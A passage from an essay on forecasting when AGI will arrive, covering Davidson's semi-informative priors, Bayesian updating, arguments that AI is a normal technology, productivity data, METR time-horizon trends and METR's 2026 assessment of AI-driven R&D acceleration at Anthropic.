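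Davidson's solution is to let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first year. His central choice is 1 in 300. Each failure then adds one to the denominator, so after n failures the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + n). The chance of failing for m years in a row is the product of the yearly chances of failure:

(299 + n)/(300 + n) × (300 + n)/(301 + n) × … = (299 + n)/(299 + n + m)

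Almost everything cancels, because each numerator equals the denominator before it. Subtracting the result from 1 gives

chance of success in the next m years = m/(299 + n + m)

The chance of AGI in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or about 4 percent. If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures, and the chance for the following ten years will be 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or about 2.6 percent.

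The seventy years of failure explain little of this low figure. In 1956 the same formula gave 10/309, or 3.2 percent, for the next ten years, so the failures since then have lowered the estimate by only 0.6 percentage points. Someone who gives each year a 1-in-300 chance expects decades of failure and learns little from seeing them. Davidson concludes that the field's failure so far cannot justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5 percent. Forecasters who go that low must have expected, before anyone had tried, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

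The less confident a forecaster is in the first-trial probability, the more each failure lowers the estimate. In Davidson's calculations, fifty failures lower a yearly chance of 1 in 100 to 1 in 600 for a forecaster with hardly any confidence in the starting figure, but only to 1 in 105 for a very confident one. His own setting gives 1 in 150, which seems about right for a question with no close precedents. Using the other setting he finds plausible makes little difference. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, it lowers the 2036 estimate from 4.2 to 3.6 percent.

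### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

The first-trial probability does most of the work, and Davidson bases it on four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
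| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson lists 11 ambitious technologies that succeeded, which took a median of 75 years. He discounts this list heavily because it leaves out the fields that failed. His cautious figure of 1 in 300 implies a 25 percent chance of success within a century of trying. He checks the method against technologies under development in 2020. He counts about ten that would be transformative and expects fewer than one in twenty of them to arrive within ten years, so a method that gave each of them a high chance would predict far too many.

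The reference classes most like AGI have the worst data. AI Impacts collected the best data, which covers mathematical conjectures, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. Davidson calls all four arguments "fairly weak" and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more in either direction. A first-trial probability of 1 in 1,000 gives a 1.5 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and 1 in 100 gives 8.9 percent.

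This leaves room for reference class tennis, but Davidson does at least answer one such challenge. A critic could say that people have tried to automate their work since civilization began, so the count of failures should start in 5000 BC. That lowers the 4.2 percent to 0.2 percent. Davidson replies that technology advanced far more slowly in the ancient world than it does now, so an ancient year should count as only a small part of a trial. When he weights the years by population, economic growth or technical progress, the chance rises to about 3 percent.

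### Counting research instead of years

Calendar time is a crude measure of effort in a field that has grown as much as AI, so Davidson also defines a trial as a given percentage increase in all the AI research ever done. If the increase is 1 percent, each doubling of the total counts as about 70 trials, however long it takes. He expected unusually many trials between 2021 and 2036 because AI research was growing fast, and this raises his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4 to 8 percent. Counting growth in the computing power used for the largest AI systems raises it to 15 percent.

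For his overall estimate, he gives each way of counting a weight of 30 percent and the possibility that AGI is impossible a weight of 10 percent. The plain weighted average is 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.3 × 15, or about 8 percent, and his full calculation gives the same result. His low and high estimates are 1 and 18 percent. His central estimate for AGI by 2100 is 20 percent.

The weights come from intuition, as Davidson says, and some readers doubt that the model makes sense. One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the framework from the research group Epoch AI, objected that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", and that we couldn't sensibly give one a probability or learn much from it about later trials. But Davidson needs only a spread of beliefs about how much total effort AGI will take, and the trials are a convenient way to describe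 that spread. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These models give success a much lower probability in the early decades, but after a few decades their probabilities are within a factor of two of his simpler model's, because the forecaster doesn't know how many steps are left.

The framework's main limitation is that Davidson chose to withhold evidence of what AI can do from the person in isolation. He acknowledges that some people consider this evidence the most important available.

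### Adding evidence from inside the field

A prior is a forecaster's estimate before looking at the specific evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the way to update it. The rule is simplest with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Davidson's calendar-year formula gives a 10 in 379 chance that AGI will arrive in the ten years after 2026, which is odds of 10 to 369. Suppose that what we have seen of AI by the end of 2026 is 20 times more probable if AGI will arrive in those ten years than if it will come later or never. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio gives 200 to 369, a probability of 200/569, or about 35 percent.

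The likelihood ratio of 20 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured this ratio, and most of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive is over how large it is. The table gives the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 for several likelihood ratios and first-trial probabilities.

| First-trial probability | No further evidence | 5 times likelier | 20 times likelier | 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
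| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 4% | 16% | 48% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 12% | 35% | 73% |
| 1/100 | 6% | 23% | 54% | 86% |

Two forecasters who start from the same base rate, the one in the middle row, can still end up at 12 and 73 percent if they use different likelihood ratios. Their disagreement would look like a clash between the inside view and the outside view. The likelihood ratio, roughly like ρ in Kahneman and Tversky's correction, determines how far the details of the case should move the forecast from the base rate.

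The philosopher Dan Williams, who leans toward the slower forecasts himself, gives examples of the disputed evidence in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He writes that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every few months, and that in November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. If general intelligence is mostly a matter of doing longer and harder tasks, we would hardly expect such results in a world where AGI is fifty years away, so the likelihood ratio is large. But AI might become superb at problems whose answers a computer can check while staying poor at everything else. We would then see the same proofs whether AGI was near or fifty years away, and they would be weak evidence about when it will come.

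Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence more than once. Five results that each triple the odds of AGI would together multiply the odds by 243 if they were independent. If all five follow from one improvement in how companies train their models, the right multiplier is closer to three.

Evidence can also lower the odds. In 2021, Davidson thought his framework's predictions for the next few years were too high because the best systems then were far less capable than AGI. A forecaster today has to judge how much of that gap has closed.

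### Default scepticism

Many people reject talk of a singularity without working through any of this. Williams calls their starting point "default scepticism", the view that crazy things rarely happen and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The people whose predictions he discusses expect AI to automate AI research within a few years, then surpass the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, and transform the world very soon afterward. That would be the largest and fastest transformation in human history, so its prior probability should be low.

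This seems right to me as a starting point—

a fair-minded reader might say—but how low should the probability be? "Crazy things" is not a reference class that anyone can count, and on its own the phrase amounts to what Kokotajlo called the anti-weirdness heuristic. Davidson's class of transformative technologies turns the same instinct into a number. He assumes that two developments in history had an impact comparable to AGI, allows for how much faster technology advances now, and gets a yearly chance of less than 1 in 130. Over ten years that comes to at most about 7 percent, which is low but far from negligible.

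The demand for extraordinary evidence can also be quantified. Starting from a prior of 2.6 percent, the evidence must be about 37 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives within ten years as in one where it doesn't to raise the probability to 50 percent, and about 330 times as likely to raise it to 90 percent. A sceptic with this prior can therefore reasonably resist a few impressive demonstrations, but not an unlimited number.

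Some sceptics go further and argue that no forecast of this kind can have any basis. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi has called predictions of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 baseless, because nobody can specify the operations a machine would need to carry out to build something smarter than people. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that this argument would rule out giving a probability for any invention before it existed. He compares it to Nassim Taleb's remark that a Stone Age planner who could predict the wheel would already know how to build one. Davidson's person in isolation has no idea how to build AGI but can still give a sensible, if vague, estimate.

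Williams himself knows of no decisive argument against the fast forecasts, and he points out that the best sceptical arguments concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction. They are reasons to think that AI will improve itself more slowly and change the world more gradually than enthusiasts expect.

### AI as a normal technology

The speed and scale of AGI's effects depend on more than when someone builds it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when companies build it into widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast when the capability will exist, and economists when it will change the economy. One person could therefore be right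 to predict AGI by 2030 and another right to predict no major effect on jobs until 2045.

Electricity is the standard example of a long gap between the adoption of a technology and the productivity gains from it. In American manufacturing, the gains came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. The economic historian Paul David explained that factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which required new factories and managers who knew how to run them.

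The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI will follow a similar path in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, an autonomous and potentially superintelligent entity to which the history of technology no longer applies. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, some of them decided that AI must be normal after all. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that these new supporters might not have understood the thesis. It doesn't depend on any one model being weak, so one very strong model does not refute it.

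In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research. But they still think how fast people and organizations change will limit the transformation more than how fast AI improves.

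Their example is medicine. AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. If finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight, cutting the search to a single day would only shorten the whole process from twelve years to about eight. Kapoor and his co-authors think most sceptics stop at this point, and they want to ask how drug testing itself could become faster. That is sensible, but it weakens the forecast of slow change, because past delays are a weaker guide to future ones if governments and companies can remove the bottlenecks.

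The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the thesis more directly in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues against six of the thesis's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict "speed limits" apply to AI progress. Sarma and colleagues summarize the usual reason for expecting a faster spread. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself, but a sufficiently capable AI might learn how a particular company works, fit in as a new employee would, and solve the problems that slow its own adoption. Competition between companies and countries would add to the pressure to adopt it.

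This is a good reason to doubt that AGI would take as long as electricity did, but it applies less to bottlenecks outside the company. A machine that can do a lawyer's work still needs permission to practice, and one that designs a power station has to wait for people to build it, at least until robots can. The comparison with electricity therefore seems more reliable for factories, hospitals and courts than for work done entirely on computers.

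*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes like this one are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, and only secondarily about AI. That fits much of the argument over electricity, in which both sides accept the same dates but disagree about whether they apply to AI. But whether an AI can learn a job without anyone reorganizing the company around it is a question about the technology, and tests can help answer it.

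### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin reaches a similar forecast by asking what people will buy as computing gets cheaper. Most of *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", is a review of Kurzweil's book that he first posted as *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005). He republished the review in October 2026 after reading a discussion of Moll and Imas's growth forecast and realizing that he had already sketched the relevant analysis.

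In 2005 Quiggin observed that rapid progress had been narrow. People whose lives centred on computers saw technology advancing rapidly, while Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier to do the same shopping and commuting. He saw two ways this could continue. Computers might go on doing much the same things at almost no cost, and so add less and less to growth. Or digital methods might take over one industry after another, and each would then progress as fast as computing. This had already happened in communications, where he put technical progress at 4 or 5 percent a year for decades and 70 percent a year after about 1990.

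Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. With a constant elasticity ε, the amount people buy is proportional to the price raised to the power −ε, so

total spending ∝ price^(1 − ε)

Suppose the price of computing falls a thousandfold over twenty years, roughly the pace of Moore's law. If the elasticity ε is exactly 1, people buy a thousand times as much and spend the same as before. If ε is 1.2, spending quadruples, and if it is 0.8, spending falls to a quarter. Computing's share of the economy therefore grows when the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Growth continues at its familiar rate of around 3 percent only if the elasticity stays very close to 1, a condition economists call a knife-edge.

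Quiggin suggested that the balance might hold because, in some problems such as weather forecasting, each equal step of improvement requires multiplying the amount of computing. Even an exponential fall in the price of computing then brings only steady gains. AI training is somewhat similar. Sarma and colleagues note that doubling the computing power or data behind a model improves its measured performance by a fairly constant fraction. But a small gain in accuracy can make a system reliable enough for a new job, so steady technical progress does not guarantee steady demand.

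The argument supports Quiggin's subtitle less than it first appears to, because it makes slow, stable growth the special case and doesn't produce a figure of twenty years. In 2005 he was unconvinced that the singularity was near, but he would not rule out unprecedented growth and thought that even a small chance of it was worth planning for. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) writes that superintelligent agents would let AI take over the economy if they became real. Otherwise, AI might transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave others largely alone, and investors would lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He finds this slower outcome "a bit more plausible" but says no one can tell for sure.

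His best evidence is that computing's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant for decades. But for most of that time, computers could not replace a worker in most jobs. If AI could, employers would spend on computation some of the money that now goes to wages, and the past elasticity of demand would be a poor guide to future demand.

### Fast adoption, flat figures

People have adopted AI very quickly by some measures. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But using a product is a much smaller step than rebuilding a company around it. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), a talk to historians, Lee Vinsel described the adoption of generative AI as so normal that it is boring.

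In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues reported that gains from AI had not yet appeared in aggregate economic statistics. They cite research that found hardly any effect on the Danish labor market through early 2024. The Danish data end too early to be much use in judging the systems of late 2026.

Growth figures over a longer period also show little sign of acceleration. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compares Kurzweil's expectation of accelerating growth with the American record from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged this mismatch as a puzzle in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

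Earlier studies help explain how heavy use can produce so little measurable gain. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities and substantially worse work on tasks outside them. In a trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers using AI tools from early 2025 took 19 percent longer to finish their tasks, yet believed the tools had sped them up by 20 percent. Both results concern models far weaker than those of late 2026, so they are poor evidence about what AI can do for a programmer now. The programmers' misjudgment is a better reason for caution, because much of the evidence that AI saves time comes from users' own reports.

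Narayanan and Kapoor would expect flat productivity figures, but so would many of their opponents. According to what economists call the productivity J-curve, companies adopting a new technology first spend heavily on training, software and reorganization. The costs appear at once and the benefits later, so measured productivity can stagnate or fall before it rises. Electricity would also have looked disappointing ten years after factories began to install it. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore close to 1, and the figures should not change anyone's view much.

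The adoption figures so far count against the most extreme forecasts, in which very capable AI transforms the economy almost as soon as it exists. About three years after ChatGPT's rapid spread, AI had still not visibly changed the economy as a whole. Anyone who expects the next, more capable systems to spread much faster must explain why they would not meet the same obstacles. The usual explanation is that these systems will be able to do the work of adoption themselves. The figures are not evidence for or against this, because they come from companies in which people still do most of that work.

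## The case from measured progress inside AI research

Productivity figures come mostly from companies that use AI. The forecasters who expect the fastest change look at the companies that build it. They consider how capable the models are, how quickly they are improving and how much AI research the models already do. This is an inside view because it predicts AI progress from its causes. It has changed a great deal since 2020, when it relied mainly on the price of computing power.

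### From the brain to the time horizon

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published the best-known forecast of the older kind. She asked how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, and used biology to estimate it. On her central assumption, the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person of about thirty has lived for 10⁹ seconds, so a machine that learned as efficiently as people do would need

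10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

At the other extreme, she estimated that evolution had used about 10⁴¹ operations, counting the nervous systems of all the animals that led up to humans. Her other "biological anchors" lay in between. She then estimated when someone would be able and willing to pay for each amount, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

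The largest anchor is 10¹⁷ times the smallest, so the date depended heavily on how much weight she gave to each. The method also made little use of what existing AI systems could do.

Time horizons bring in that evidence. METR, the research group whose trial found that AI tools slowed programmers down, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. When Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, looked back at a forecast she had made that January, the longest horizon at the time of the forecast had been about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. If horizons double every d months, the horizon t months later is

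horizon = 5 hours × 2^(t/d)

METR's original doubling time of seven months gives a time horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, and a doubling time of four months gives 40. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, guessed 24. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative. But METR had so few tasks of that length that the estimate's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

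The doubling time has fallen. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised figures from early 2026, horizons grew about threefold a year until 2024 and have since grown tenfold a year, which means doubling about every three and a half months. METR's latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), came out on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months and reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially on a new set of much longer tasks.

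Small changes in the doubling time move the forecast by years. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours. A model would reach that length in mid-2028 if the doubling time is four months, and in mid-2030 if it is seven. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent speed of progress to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Companies could increase spending on this quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this spending takes up a large part of them.

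The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, which METR had treated as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

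A more serious complaint is that the tasks are too tidy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style extrapolations with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 177 times the one inside Google, which puts those horizons at about twelve and nine minutes respectively.

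Part of the gap comes from requiring 80 percent success. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, so their horizon at 50 percent success would be far longer than twelve minutes. Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete as stated, an objection Naam discusses. If 15 percent of tasks were impossible, a model would need to succeed at 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall.

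Even if the whole gap is real, its effect on the forecast depends on whether it is growing. A constant factor of 133 is about seven doublings, which would delay every milestone by a little over two years. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the extrapolations overstate how fast the horizon is growing as well as how long it is.

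### Adding the speedup

Extending a time-horizon trend assumes that whatever drove progress in the past will keep driving it at the same rate. The AI Futures Project built its AI Futures Model to simulate how AI could speed up the research that produces better AI. The model forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones. The earliest is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

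The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) comes later, roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The first version of the model used time horizons to estimate how much progress an Automated Coder would require. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to one, though, and the forecasters disagreed about whether horizons would keep doubling at a steady rate or faster and faster. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They preferred uplift, and gave a simple version of the calculation. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate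 the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo thought engineers were working twice as fast because of AI, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. So

months to go = 5 × log₂[(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)] ≈ 21

which gives May 2028. After weighing all three methods and other evidence, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Lifland's 80 percent range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. One model can evidently accommodate very different expectations.

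The weak point is the estimate of uplift, which relies on surveys of Anthropic's employees. Their average answer rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters assumed slower growth, partly because an unusually strong model had arrived near the end of the period.

METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey of this kind in its review of the company's February risk report. It found that the survey was small, that its framing and answer options were poor, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Controlled experiments would be better, but they have become hard to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR trial that began in August 2025. Many developers declined to take part because they did not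 want to work without AI, even on only some of their tasks. Those who expected AI to help them most were probably the most likely to decline, so the trial would understate the speedup.

### What the companies measure

AI companies have begun to publish their own figures. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also estimates that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

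OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published that month, OpenAI announced that it had met the goal and was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of activity, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

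That warning applies to most of these numbers. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers, the top tenth, increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August, and Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day in November. This shows that researchers find the agents worth using, or at least that they are allowed to keep using them. But a company can write eight times as much code without its models improving any faster, so the models' progress has to be measured directly.

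### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR had a small team at Anthropic, equivalent to two or three people working full time. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. It also saw Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR is funded by donations. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it does not accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

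METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published on November 5. Its main conclusion is that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR called this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The published evidence comes mostly from one measure. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

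| Analysis | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. METR offers two interpretations of the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

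Including unreleased models raised the estimate from Anthropic's earlier 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could see one sudden jump, at the model called Mythos, with no change in pace before or after. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration under way in October 2026, perhaps about 80 percent. It thought other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

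Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. The redacted passages include METR's analysis of bottlenecks and its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can check the benchmark estimate in some detail, but they have to trust METR's judgment for the 80 percent.

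There is some reason to trust METR's result, since METR had nothing obvious to gain from it and Anthropic, the company it was judging, had leaned towards a lower figure. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic considered it plausible that the factor exceeded 2, but thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

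The factor of 2 matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as a pace twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, where AI's work is a plausible cause. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company said it might imminently meet this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

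### Why twice as fast is a large change

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks doubling the pace of AI progress requires far more than each researcher working twice as fast. Cotra attributes gains in model capability to more computing power for training and better algorithms. If training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to account for all the extra speed. If algorithms used to provide half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the total, because (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2. If they used to provide two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra rounds this to between two and three times, since METR's estimate is uncertain and not all of the acceleration comes from AI.

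Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In the simple model she uses, the two are equally important, and

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × experimental compute)

With experimental compute unchanged, a two- to threefold speedup therefore needs four to nine times as much labor. Each discovery also makes the next one harder to find, so labor has to keep growing faster than before to hold the new pace. Allowing for several months of this, Cotra estimates a speedup of about ten times in researchers' work, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. She stresses that this differs from having ten times as many researchers, because a team of ten does not get ten times as much done as one person.

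Informal polls at Anthropic gave a similar number, about twelve times. The agreement impressed Cotra, though she calls her own figure very uncertain. But if researchers are not working around ten times as fast, either Anthropic's progress has not doubled or something other than their labor explains much of it.

### From a speedup to a date

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which estimated that METR's findings imply an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 times. Taking 80 percent of the excess over 1 in METR's benchmark estimate gives about the same answer (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4 percent. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher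 whose models of research speed several of these forecasters use, had also expected a smaller speedup for the year, between 1.15 and 1.3 times.

They then estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
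| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup that each extra point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The AI Futures Model gives the earliest date because it lets automation speed up later progress, while most of the simpler extrapolations do not. Its date moves later if the simulations must also match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, because that implies slower growth than in most runs that reach 1.7 by November.

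All the authors now expect SAR to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had previously given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. Reaching TED-AI by then also requires superhuman skill at AI research to carry over quickly to other fields.

The six methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Several start from the same acceleration at Anthropic, and others start from the company's own surveys and estimates. If METR's figure is too high, many of the dates are too early.

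The last method also treats the speedup of 1.7 as an observation, but it is a guess about causes applied to an uncertain measurement. When a measurement is this far from a model's forecast, some of the doubt should fall on the measurement. Suppose METR's findings would be ten times as likely if the true speedup were at least 1.7 as they would be if it were lower. By Bayes' rule, a prior of 4 percent for a speedup that large would then rise to about 29 percent, which is still far from certainty. The ratio of ten is only an illustration, and a forecaster who already thought the model too conservative would start with a higher prior.

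Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's result but did not go as far as the new forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

### From mathematics to machine learning

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view by different reasoning. Earlier in 2026, he expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says AI as good as the best human AI researchers may be only a couple of years away, or possibly a couple of months. He now expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

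Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the famous problems that carry a million-dollar reward. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel accepts this, but argues that a great deal must be possible without those abilities, since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without them.

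He thinks AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians prove theorems largely to understand something, so a long list of settled conjectures is of limited use to them. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and will adopt a trick that works even if nobody can explain it.

Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Its central idea, attention, was already in use, and one AI researcher told him that people could have combined the pieces two years earlier. If many such combinations remain undiscovered, AI systems that have read everything and keep trying should find them quickly.

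The argument is persuasive about which skills matter, but it omits the difficulty of testing new ideas. A computer can check a finished proof with little computation, whereas a training method has to be tested by experiment. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so a company may have to spend heavily before it knows whether the method works. Thousands of AI researchers would also have to share the same limited supply of chips for these experiments.

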